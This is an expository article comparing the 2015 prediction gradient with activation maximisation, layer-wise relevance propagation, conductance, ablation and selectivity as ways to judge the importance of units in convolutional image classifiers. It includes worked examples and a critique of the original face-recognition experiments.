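# The prediction gradient compared with activation maximisation, layer-wise relevance propagation and other attribution methods

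## What are these methods trying to explain?

The prediction gradient measures how much an image classifier's predicted probability for a class changes when the output of one of its inner units changes slightly. Lo, Cohen and Ding introduced it in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). It is one of many techniques for explaining convolutional neural networks, the type of network that long dominated image recognition. Most of these techniques are attribution methods, which score each unit or pixel by how much it matters to one output. Activation maximisation, an older technique, produces a picture instead.

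These methods do not all measure the same thing, so two of them can rank the same units differently without either being wrong. No published study appears to test the 2015 method by name against the others, so most of the evidence on how it compares concerns closely related methods.

### One image through a convolutional classifier

Lo and colleagues studied a network small enough to trace from input to output. It used greyscale photographs of 60 × 60 pixels to tell apart the 15 people in the Yale face database.

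The first layer has five filters, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights. To apply a filter, the network multiplies each of the 25 pixels in a patch by its corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is the output of one unit. The same filter then moves to the next patch, and the outputs from all positions form a feature map, also called a channel. The map is bright where the image matches the filter's pattern. If the filter is applied only where it fits entirely inside the image, each map has 56 × 56 units.

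Max pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest output in every 2 × 2 block, which leaves 28 × 28 values. The second layer has eight filters that each take all five shrunken maps as input, so they can detect combinations of the earlier patterns. The third layer has ten filters. With the same assumption about edges, the three layers contain 20,928 units but only 23 feature maps, which is one practical reason to score whole maps.

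Lo and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as the activation function. It squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, so a unit near either limit hardly reacts to further changes in its input. Most later classifiers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) lists ReLU with max pooling as the most common choice. A ReLU unit is either off, with output and slope both 0, or on, with slope 1. Several results about attribution hold for ReLU but not for tanh.

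After the last pooling step, 160 values remain from the face. They feed a layer of 20 units, and these feed 15 outputs, one class score per person. The softmax function turns the scores S into probabilities:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

For three classes with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. A unit that raises every class's score by the same amount therefore affects the class score but not the probability, so a method's results can depend on which of the two it explains.

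### Derivatives and the backward pass

Suppose one unit has an output of 0.40 for a certain face, and the probability of the correct person is 0.700. An experimenter raises the unit's output to 0.41, recomputes the later layers and finds a probability of 0.702. The probability rose by 0.002 when the output rose by 0.01, a ratio of 0.2. The derivative, ∂p/∂o, is the value this ratio approaches as the change in output shrinks towards zero.

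A unit can affect the output only through the units it feeds. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the derivative as a sum over all paths from the unit to the output. Each path adds the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. The slopes can change from image to image, so the derivative describes a unit on one image. For example, a unit might feed two ReLU units with weights 0.5 and −1, which feed a class score with weights 2 and 0.5. If both ReLU units are on, the paths add 1 and −0.5, and the derivative is 0.5. If the ReLU unit behind the weight of −1 is off on another image, its path adds 0 and the derivative is 1, although no weight has changed.

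Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the derivatives without listing the paths. It starts at the output, calculates the derivative for each unit in the last hidden layer, and uses those values to calculate the derivatives in the layer before. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of a chosen output with respect to every unit in the network. Nudging the units of the face network one at a time would take 20,928 additional forward passes. The backward pass can also continue to the image and give a derivative for each pixel. Ayyar and colleagues note that training omits this step because training does not alter the image.

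A derivative describes only very small changes. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) warns that gradient-based explanations of inner neurons are only as good as the local straight-line approximation they rely on, and that they cannot directly provide causal explanations.

### Four meanings of "important"

*What makes this unit respond?* This is a question about the unit's input. Researchers answer it with activation maximisation, which *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) defines as a search for the image x* that makes a neuron's activation a(x) as large as possible:

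x* = arg max_x a(x)

The search also uses gradients, but they run from the unit back to the pixels and show how to change each pixel to raise the unit's output, as the review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) explains. For a hidden unit, the search doesn't use the class scores. A unit might respond strongly to spectacles even though the weights after it pass almost none of that response on to any class. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) makes the same distinction, objecting that the large literature on what hidden units do doesn't settle how much they matter to a prediction.

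The prediction gradient measures how sensitive a class probability is to an inner unit, as a saliency map does for pixels. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses a car detector to show what sensitivity leaves out. Sensitivity analysis addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", but a user may want to know what makes it a car at all. In the paper's formulation, each pixel's score is its squared derivative, and the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. They therefore break down the output's local variation but don't explain its value.

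Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and conductance both try to explain how much a given unit contributed to the score. LRP passes the class score backwards through the layers and divides it among the units. Conductance, which *How Important Is a Neuron?* introduced, measures how much of an attribution from input to output flows through a given hidden unit.

Contribution and sensitivity can rank the inputs of a linear model in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a forecast of future capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the forecast is far more sensitive to the second investment. But if the investor has put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the forecast and the second only 500. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) criticises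 sensitivity analysis because a derivative in a linear model contains only the weight, so the actual pixel value does not affect the result.

Ablation measures what would happen without a unit by switching it off. Gradient times activation, the derivative multiplied by the unit's output, estimates the same effect with little compute. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derive it by ignoring curvature and extending the local slope in a straight line from the unit's output h to zero. The predicted change in the training loss C, a measure of the network's error, is then −(∂C/∂h) · h. According to *How Important Is a Neuron?*, papers that speculate about the importance of hidden units tend to use either this product or the activation alone as a proxy.

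In the investment example, contribution and removal give the same answer, since taking out the first investment lowers the forecast by 1,050. In a nonlinear network, the two can differ. Suppose two units have outputs a = b = 1, and the class score is min(1, a + b), their sum capped at 1. Slightly increasing either output doesn't change the score, and neither does removing one unit, because the other keeps the score at 1. Removing both lowers it to 0. A method that has to divide the whole score between two identical units must give each of them half. So each unit has a contribution of 0.5 and a removal effect of 0, and both figures are correct.

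Ancona and colleagues call methods based on tiny changes "local" and methods that measure an effect against a baseline, a reference value such as zero, "global". "Global" in this sense still refers to a single image. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local methods separately from global ones, since the two groups capture subtly different things. Comparing the prediction gradient with LRP goes against this recommendation, because the prediction gradient is local and LRP is global.

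### Units and pixels, images and classes

Importance scores can be assigned to units in the network or to pixels in the image, but one kind of score does not automatically convert into the other. Knowing that the fourth feature map of the second layer matters does not reveal what it detects, and a heatmap over a face does not identify the filters that produced it. LRP gives both kinds of score in one backward pass, because it redistributes the class score through the units to reach the pixels.

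Feature maps have values at many positions, so there is also a choice of how to combine them. Lo and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies LRP to a convolutional network that takes genetic sequences as input. It sums the relevance over positions and keeps the sign, so a filter can count for or against a given cell type. The two rules can rank the same maps differently. A map with values of 2, −2 and 1 at three positions has a norm of 3 and a signed sum of 1. A map with values of 1, 1 and 0 has a norm of about 1.4 and a signed sum of 2, so it ranks second by norm but first by signed sum.

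These methods can also explain either a single image or a whole class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did both with gradients at the pixels. They generated an image that maximises a class score and isn't tied to any photograph, and they computed saliency maps for individual photographs, each for one class. Lo and colleagues explain a class in terms of inner units by averaging the prediction gradient over all the images of a person. This average is reliable only if the derivatives are similar across images. If a unit's derivative is 0.3 on half of the photographs and −0.3 on the other half, the average is zero even though the unit affects the output on every photograph.

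### Removing units and comparing rankings

In ablation, or knockout, the experimenter sets the output of a unit or a whole feature map to zero, runs the images through the altered network, and records a chosen measure of what has changed. Molchanov and colleagues measured the change in the loss and distinguished its signed value from its absolute size, since removing a map sometimes improves a network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) used accuracy, and distinguished the drop over all classes from the largest drop in any single class. Removing a unit that serves one class out of hundreds will barely change the overall accuracy but may sharply reduce the accuracy for that class.

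The method is slow. VGG-16, a widely used classifier, has 4,224 convolutional feature maps, so testing each one alone takes 4,224 runs over the data, and testing every combination would take 2 to the power of 4,224. Experimenters therefore remove maps one at a time or in a fixed order, but single removals miss units that back each other up, like the pair under the ceiling. Zero is also not a fully neutral replacement value. For a ReLU unit it means "off", which happens on ordinary images, but for a tanh unit it is the middle of the range.

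Ablation is still the most common way to evaluate scores that take less compute, because it measures an effect that actually occurs. But it favours scores that estimate the ablation result, such as gradient times activation, over the prediction gradient, which estimates something else.

To compare a cheap ranking with an ablation ranking, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. With n items and no ties, it is

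ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here is a made-up case with four feature maps:

| Feature map | Rank by gradient | Rank by ablation | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If ablation had ranked the maps B, D, A, C, ρ would have been 0.

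With only four items, a random ranking would score 0.8 or more one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders do. The coefficient also gives every place in the ranking equal weight. Swapping C and D instead of A and B would also have given 0.8, although only swapping A and B changes which feature map counts as the most important.

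## What is the prediction gradient, and how was it tested?

Lo and colleagues presented the prediction gradient at a conference on face and gesture recognition in Ljubljana in May 2015. Earlier work had mostly translated what a unit had learned back into pixels, which they thought revealed little about how a network uses its units. They wanted a single number for each unit and class, without running a separate optimisation.

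### From one unit to a whole class

For each photograph, the face network gives 15 probabilities, y₁ to y₁₅, one per person. The prediction gradient of a unit with output o is the list of their derivatives:

∂y/∂o = (∂y₁/∂o, …, ∂y₁₅/∂o)

If the entry for one person is 0.2 and the entry for another is −0.15, a small rise in the unit's output makes the first person more probable, and most of that increase comes from the second person's probability. In their experiments, Lo and colleagues used only the entry for the correct person. They suggested that the other entries could help explain why a network makes certain mistakes. They describe the gradient as the unit's contribution to the output, although a derivative measures how sensitive the output is to the unit.

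The class gradient is the average of the prediction gradient over all n photographs of one person:

(1/n) Σ_j ∂y⁽ʲ⁾/∂o

This equals the derivative of the average prediction, because averaging and differentiating can happen in either order. Lo and colleagues found the second order easier to run in parallel.

Lo and colleagues treat each feature map as one feature. Its convolutional gradient is the Frobenius norm of the derivatives g₁, g₂ and so on at its positions:

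δ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

The norm discards position and sign. A map with a derivative of 0.1 at each of four positions has the same norm, 0.2, as a map with −0.1 at each. But raising the first map's outputs makes the person more probable, while raising the second map's outputs makes the person less probable.

Lo and colleagues don't make clear whether they averaged over photographs before or after taking the norm. The order can matter a great deal, because derivatives with opposite signs cancel only if the averaging comes first.

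### Does training already compute it?

Lo and colleagues claim that the prediction gradient takes no additional effort because training computes it anyway. Their argument rests on the chain rule. If a weight w feeds a unit with output o, the derivative of the loss L is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂o · ∂o/∂w

and the prediction gradient is the middle factor.

However, backpropagation doesn't normally compute this factor separately. It starts at the loss, so by the time it reaches the unit it has already combined the first two factors into one number:

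∂L/∂o = Σ_k (∂L/∂y_k)(∂y_k/∂o)

Whether the entry for the correct person can be recovered from this sum depends on the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. No other class's probability appears in the formula, so only one term of the sum remains:

∂L/∂o = −(1/p) · ∂p/∂o

Multiplying the loss gradient by −p therefore gives the entry that Lo and colleagues analysed. For example, if p is 0.7 and the loss gradient is −0.286, the prediction gradient for the correct person is 0.2. A squared-error loss over all 15 outputs would mix the entries, and they couldn't be separated using the loss gradient alone. Lo and colleagues don't say which loss they used.

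Even with cross-entropy, computing the entries for the other 14 people takes 13 more backward passes. The last entry follows from the rest because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0. The extra computation is small with 15 classes but large with 1,000. The weights also change throughout training, so gradients for the finished network require another pass over the photographs. This fits the same paper's more modest claim that computing the gradients for a whole data set is no slower than one epoch (one training pass through the data).

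In *Understanding Deep Networks with Gradients*, Lo and Ding repeat the face study. They once state the claim more cautiously, writing that backpropagation does "most calculations", but restate the original claim a few lines later.

### Knocking out feature maps

The Yale database has 165 photographs, 11 of each of 15 people, taken under different conditions. Lo and colleagues trained their network on 75% of the photographs and kept the rest for testing. After 250 epochs, its error rate was 4.88%, which matches two mistakes on 41 test photographs. They then froze the network's weights.

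Before averaging the gradients for each person, they checked whether the gradients were similar across that person's photographs. They used three photographs each of three people and drew the 23 feature maps as circles, with brighter circles for larger convolutional gradients. Mostly the same circles were bright in all the photographs of one person, while the pattern differed between people. This supports the averaging, but the check was visual and covered only nine photographs.

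The main test was a series of knockouts. For each of five people, Lo and colleagues ranked the feature maps by convolutional gradient and set the output of the strongest map to zero, then the two strongest, and so on up to ten. They also removed up to 20 of the weakest maps in the same way. At each step they measured the error on that person's photographs and on everyone's.

Removing one or two of the strongest maps had little effect, but removing three or more had a strong one. The network failed to recognise person 12 after four removals and person 10 after eight. After ten removals, the error was close to 100% for all five rankings. Guessing at random among 15 people would give an error of about 93%.

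Removing the weakest maps had much less effect overall. With ten removed, the error on everyone's photographs was still below 25%, and with 15 removed, it was below 50% for many of the rankings. So the ranking clearly distinguishes maps the network needs from maps it can largely do without.

The results for individual people were less regular. For person 12, removing the seven weakest maps sharply increased the error, but removing two more reduced it. Lo and colleagues suggest that some weak maps, or sets of them, harm the network. The two later removals may instead have happened to offset the damage from the earlier ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the maps were removed in only one order.

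Removing maps in the order of one person's ranking also made the network worse at recognising other people. When Lo and colleagues removed the strongest maps for person 7, the network began to misclassify some other people before it misclassified person 7. They report that the error on the person's own photographs seemed to rise faster than the overall error only for persons 10 and 15. Lo and Ding conclude that strong units are useful across classes.

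The knockouts used all 165 photographs, about three-quarters of which came from the training set, so the results mostly describe how the network handles faces it was trained on. They also cover only one small network, and the paper doesn't report whether a network with different starting weights would give similar results.

### Which maps ranked highest and lowest?

The paper lists the eight strongest and eight weakest feature maps for each of the five people. The ends of the five rankings look like this:

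| Person | Strongest map | Gradient | Weakest map | Gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Layer 1, map 5 | 0.25153 | Layer 3, map 2 | 0.03227 | 7.8 |
| 12 | Layer 1, map 5 | 0.08089 | Layer 3, map 6 | 0.01925 | 4.2 |
| 7 | Layer 1, map 5 | 0.02247 | Layer 3, map 6 | 0.00728 | 3.1 |
| 10 | Layer 3, map 1 | 0.00369 | Layer 3, map 6 | 0.00071 | 5.2 |
| 14 | Layer 3, map 5 | 0.00202 | Layer 3, map 2 | 0.00025 | 8.1 |

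Maps 2 and 6 of the third layer are the two weakest for all five people. Maps 2 and 4 of the second layer are also among the weakest eight for all five. If the five rankings were unrelated, the expected number of maps among the weakest eight for everyone would be about 0.1, but there are four. Map 1 of the third layer is among the strongest eight for everyone.

The ranks of some maps do depend on the person. Map 5 of the third layer is the strongest for person 14 but the seventh weakest for person 12. Map 3 of the same layer ranks fourth for person 14 and is among the weakest eight for persons 7, 12 and 15. The convolutional gradient therefore seems to reflect both how useful a map is to the network in general and how relevant it is to one person, with low general usefulness explaining many of the lowest ranks.

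Lo and colleagues also used the gradients to look for maps that had stopped being useful. In pictures of the filter outputs, map 1 of the first layer, map 4 of the second and map 2 of the third seemed to detect very little. All three had low gradients, which gives the measure some independent support. They also listed three maps whose weakness was harder to see, including map 9 of the third layer. But that map is the seventh strongest for person 14, so it is relevant to at least one person.

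They suggest that the weak units may have become saturated, which for a tanh unit means that its output is stuck near −1 or 1. But a unit's own saturation can't directly explain a low prediction gradient, because the derivative is taken with respect to the unit's output, so it includes the slopes of later units but not the unit's own. A unit with an output of 1 on every photograph could still have a large prediction gradient, although its output would carry no information about the face. Saturated units in later layers could lower the gradient, because the derivative includes their slopes.

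### Why gradients differ so much between people

The strongest map for person 15 has a gradient about 125 times as large as the strongest map for person 14. Even person 15's weakest map has a gradient 16 times as large as person 14's strongest. Within any one person, the strongest map's gradient is only 3 to 8 times as large as the weakest's. Lo and colleagues rescaled their diagrams to compensate for the large variation, but they didn't explain it.

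The softmax function is a likely cause. Suppose there are two classes with scores S₁ and S₂, and p is the probability of the first. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂p/∂o = p(1 − p) · (∂S₁/∂o − ∂S₂/∂o)

The part in the second pair of brackets shows how the unit affects the gap between the two scores. The factor p(1 − p) depends only on how confident the network is. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A unit with the same effect on the scores therefore has a prediction gradient about 250 times as large on a photograph where p is 0.5 as on one where p is 0.999.

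With 15 classes the factor is the same, but an average over the other 14 classes, weighted by their probabilities, replaces S₂. If the network typically gave person 14 a probability of 0.999 and person 15 a probability of 0.85, this factor alone would produce a ratio of about 125.

This explanation is an inference, because Lo and colleagues don't say which output layer the face network had or report its probabilities for each person. They call a softmax or logistic regression layer typical, and the explanation would work with either, since a logistic output would have the same factor p(1 − p). The knockout results also fit the explanation, because removing the ten strongest maps for person 14 was about as destructive as removing the ten strongest for person 15, despite the enormous difference in their gradients.

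On a single photograph, the factor multiplies every unit's gradient by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, but it can distort the average over a person's photographs. Suppose the network recognises a person with a probability of 0.999 on ten photographs and 0.5 on the eleventh. The factors for the ten confident photographs add up to about 0.01, and the factor for the uncertain one is 0.25. The uncertain photograph therefore has about 96% of the total weight, and the class gradient mostly reflects that photograph instead of the person in general. Using derivatives of the class score instead would remove this weighting, but it would leave out the unit's effect on competing classes.

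### Map size and the ranking across layers

The Frobenius norm adds up squared derivatives, so it tends to be larger for maps with more units. If the filters stay entirely inside the image, pooling leaves 28 × 28 values per map in the first layer, 12 × 12 in the second and 4 × 4 in the third. Pooling itself doesn't affect the norm, because only the largest unit in each 2 × 2 block receives a gradient.

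If all these values had the same derivative g, a map's norm would be 28g in the first layer, 12g in the second and 4g in the third. A first-layer map would score seven times as high as a third-layer map with equally influential units. This sevenfold gap is about as large as the difference between the strongest and weakest maps for one person.

Dividing each map's norm by the square root of its number of values gives the typical derivative per position, which can reverse the ranking. For person 12, the top-ranked map is in the first layer and has a norm of 0.08089, or about 0.0029 per position. The bottom-ranked map is in the third layer and has a norm of 0.01925, or about 0.0048 per position, so its units are typically more influential than those in the top-ranked map.

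Both calculations are valid. The norm gives the fastest possible change in the probability when the whole map changes by a fixed distance, while the per-position version describes a typical unit. But Lo and colleagues ranked maps from all three layers together, so their results partly depend on which calculation they used. Map size doesn't fully determine the ranking, since seven of the eight strongest maps for person 14 are in the third layer.

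Mixing layers also makes the knockouts harder to interpret. For person 12, the four strongest maps are all in the first layer, which has only five maps, and none of the eight weakest is in that layer. The network first fails to recognise person 12 when all four of the strongest maps have been removed, which leaves the later layers with only one map to work from. Removing any four first-layer maps might have had the same effect.

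Lo and colleagues' experiment shows that removing maps from the top of the ranking does much more harm than removing them from the bottom. They ran no random control, such as removing the same number of randomly chosen maps from each layer, and didn't compare their ranking with one based on the size of the outputs or weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the gradient is better than a simpler measure. The gradient also leaves out the size of a map's output, which matters because setting a nearly zero output to zero changes almost nothing. Gradient times activation takes this size into account.

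### RandomOut

A year later, the same three researchers used a related score during training in *RandomOut* (Cohen, Lo and Ding, 2016), a method for reducing the effect of a network's random starting weights. Some filters start from unhelpful values and never become useful detectors, and a network with too many of them may fail to train. RandomOut regularly checks for such filters and replaces their weights with new random ones.

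Its score, the convolutional gradient norm, has a similar name to the 2015 convolutional gradient but a different formula. For a filter k with weights w_i, it is

CGN(k) = Σ_i |∂L/∂w_i|

RandomOut uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the filter's weights, whereas the 2015 measure uses derivatives of a class probability with respect to the filter's outputs. RandomOut also adds up the absolute values of its derivatives, while the 2015 measure takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

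These differences affect which filters receive low scores. A weight's derivative includes the slope of the filter's own activation function, so a ReLU filter that is off everywhere has weight derivatives with a norm of 0. Its prediction gradient might still be large, because that derivative is taken with respect to the ReLU's output. A filter also uses each weight at many positions, and the contributions from those positions can cancel out when backpropagation adds them up.

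The two gradients also differ when the network is confidently wrong. In the two-class case with cross-entropy, the loss gradient has a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, and the prediction gradient for that class has a factor of p(1 − p). If p is 0.01, these factors are 0.99 and about 0.01, so the loss gradient is large and the prediction gradient is small.

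According to Cohen and colleagues, a filter can have a low score without being useless. If the overall error is also low, the filter may have finished learning. If the error is high, it may have overfitted the current batch of images, or it may detect something useful that can't correct the present mistakes. They therefore reset only filters with scores very close to zero, and a threshold of 10⁻⁸ worked well.

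They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with a version of the Inception-V3 network that has 6,848 filters. They first removed its batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network and make training more stable. The network then did no better than chance for 26% of the random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights. With RandomOut, it recovered from all the bad seeds, and the median accuracy rose by 3.3%.

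Putting batch normalisation back usually gave even higher accuracy than RandomOut, which at best roughly matched it, on three seeds. RandomOut's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.3% compared with 2% for batch normalisation, and it adds no layers to the finished network. In a much smaller network that detected craters on Mars, RandomOut improved accuracy about as much as adding one or two filters to each layer.

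These results suggest that filters with almost no loss gradient are safe to replace and that replacing them can help. They provide little evidence about whether a larger gradient indicates that one working filter is more important than another. The experiments also lack a comparison with resetting randomly chosen filters, so some of the benefit could come from the resetting itself.

### Later uses of gradients at units

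Lo and Ding used the prediction gradient to fool classifiers. They trained a ReLU network with a softmax output on CIFAR-10 and calculated the derivative of a chosen class's output with respect to every pixel. Adding a multiple of these derivatives to almost any training image could make the network misclassify it as the chosen class. The best multiplier was usually around 7,000, so the derivatives themselves were very small.

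However, the changes were specific to each image. A single change trained to make the network classify any image as a dog failed 88% of the time. Averaging gradients over a class requires more consistency across images. The face study may have been an easier case, since it compared whole feature maps and ignored where in each map the gradients were large. Lo (2016) also used the measure in *Querying Deep Neural Networks with Gradients* to find the most distinctive features of a face and the parts of one image that resemble another class.

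Researchers have since returned to the problem of units that stop learning, particularly in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards while its data keep changing. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the average size of the loss gradient at each neuron's output by the average for the neuron's layer. This makes a score of 1 typical for any layer and avoids the differences in scale that affect the 2015 ranking. The method resets the neurons with the lowest scores.

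They also compared gradients with outputs, a comparison missing in 2015. In a simple ReLU network that learned image classes in stages, resetting neurons with small gradients worked about as well as resetting neurons with small outputs. Gradients worked better in more complex networks. In one with normalisation layers and skip connections, removing the neurons with the smallest gradients did little harm on a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk. Like RandomOut, these experiments test only the lowest-ranked units in a ranking based on the loss.

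Liu and colleagues argue that a ReLU neuron that outputs zero must also have a gradient of zero. Their proof uses the slope of the neuron's own ReLU, so it holds for the derivative at the neuron's input but not necessarily at its output, where their score measures it. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Liu, 2025) treats the two conditions as separate and resets a neuron only if both its output and its gradient are zero. In a system that chooses the quality of streamed video, this rule improved the paper's measure of viewing quality by 178% when the available bandwidth switched between high and low, but by only 1.6% on recordings of ordinary network conditions.

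Other methods for renewing filters don't rank them by gradient. In *RePr*, Prakash, Storer and colleagues temporarily remove filters during training and restore them later. They found that existing pruning scores were not the best way to choose which filters to remove, so they ranked filters by how much they overlap with others.

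## What does activation maximisation show, and can it rank units?

Unlike the prediction gradient, activation maximisation concerns the path from the image to a unit and produces a picture. Researchers often call these pictures feature visualisations. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009 for networks trained without class labels, according to Simonyan and colleagues, who then applied it to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

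### How the search works

Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image I that gives class c a high score S_c:

arg max_I S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term is a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets its strength. The search starts from a blank image. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, and each pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the objective:

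I ← I + η(∂S_c/∂I − 2λI)

Here η is the step size. The search repeats this step many times with the network's weights fixed. It finds only a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture. To visualise a hidden unit, researchers replace the class score with the unit's output. For a feature map, they usually maximise the average output over all positions.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score because lowering the scores of other classes can also raise the class's probability. When they maximised the probability instead, the pictures were less clear.

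Suppose a unit with two input pixels has output a = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Without a penalty, the search has no maximum, because brighter pixels always raise the output. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the best image is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, which copies the unit's incoming weights. If the unit's outgoing weights were all 0, its prediction gradient would also be 0, but the image would stay the same.

In deep networks, a simple penalty often leaves the picture looking like noise. This may be because following the pixel derivatives can greatly change a network's output without drawing a recognisable object, as Lo and Ding's fooling images show. Researchers therefore add further rules, called regularisers or image priors, that favour smooth or natural-looking pictures. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, warn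 that these rules may make the pictures less faithful to what drives the unit.

A simpler variant runs a set of photographs through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most strongly. It needs no search or image prior, but it can't easily separate features that occur together. If the top photographs all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. A synthetic picture could in principle show the eyes alone, which supporters of synthesis claim is its main advantage. Another variant chooses photographs by the unit's relevance to a class instead of by the unit's output.

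*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) compares activation maximisation to the way neuroscientists look for a cell's preferred stimulus. In its example convolutional network, early units respond most to edges, middle units to textures and the last units to whole objects. Some pictures from the middle layers have no obvious meaning.

None of these pictures comes with an importance score. Some pruning methods rank units by their average output, but neither that nor the largest output a unit can reach is a reliable measure of importance, because the scale of a ReLU unit's output is arbitrary. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its output ten times as large and its prediction gradient a tenth as large, but leaves every prediction unchanged.

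### Do selective units matter more?

Selectivity avoids the problem of scale because it compares a unit's outputs with one another. It also fits the intuition behind feature visualisation, that a unit with a clear preference probably has a clear job. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more to the network. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

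(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average output for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average output for all other classes. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then set one unit or feature map at a time to zero and measured the change in the loss on test images. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the loss increase from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They concluded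 that studying highly selective units, or finding the input that most activates a single unit, "may be misleading" as a way to understand a network.

Their measure of damage covers all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* measured the largest drop in any single class. Barrett and colleagues report that this drop had a statistically significant but weak correlation with selectivity, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

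Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, got a more positive result by removing many units in sequence. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers for MNIST and FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and four for CIFAR-10. They repeated each experiment with 35 or 50 sets of starting weights.

They ranked units by two main measures. Mutual information is the amount that a unit's output reveals about the class:

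I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

Here T is the unit's output, reduced to "on" or "off", Y is the class, and H measures uncertainty. If half the images are cats and half are dogs, a unit that is on for every cat and off for every dog carries one bit of information about the class. A unit that is on for a random half of each carries none, although its output varies just as much. The other measure, a form of selectivity, finds the class for which the unit's outputs differ most from their usual pattern.

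Amjad and colleagues removed units from the top or bottom of each ranking and compared the results with removing units in random order. When they ranked the units of all layers together, removing those with the least mutual information was worse than removing units at random. The difference was small in an MNIST network trained with a penalty on large weights, but large in one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

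Ranking each layer separately usually reversed the result. In ReLU networks, removing the units with the least information generally did less damage than random removal, and removing those with the most did more. On FashionMNIST, removing the lowest-ranked 50 of the 100 units in the network's second layer had almost no effect. In the third layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing them destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others made almost no difference.

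### Why the results seem to disagree

Amjad and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Deeper units generally carried more information about the class, but they also tended to duplicate one another, so the network could lose many of them. Units in the first layer carried less information individually, but the later layers depended on them. A made-up example with four units shows the effect:

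| Unit | Layer | Information about the class | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more informative unit matters more, so the rank correlation between informativeness and importance is 1. Across all four units, it is −0.6. Lo and colleagues' rankings also mix layers, so they can have a similar problem.

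Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time, so they could also have missed units that duplicate one another. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify.

Simpson's paradox can't explain everything, because Morcos and colleagues also examined the layers of their convolutional networks separately and found no positive relationship. Those networks used batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues found the link less clear with batch normalisation and with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at 0 and 1. They did not test convolutional networks. The positive link is therefore best supported for units in the same layer of a fully connected ReLU network.

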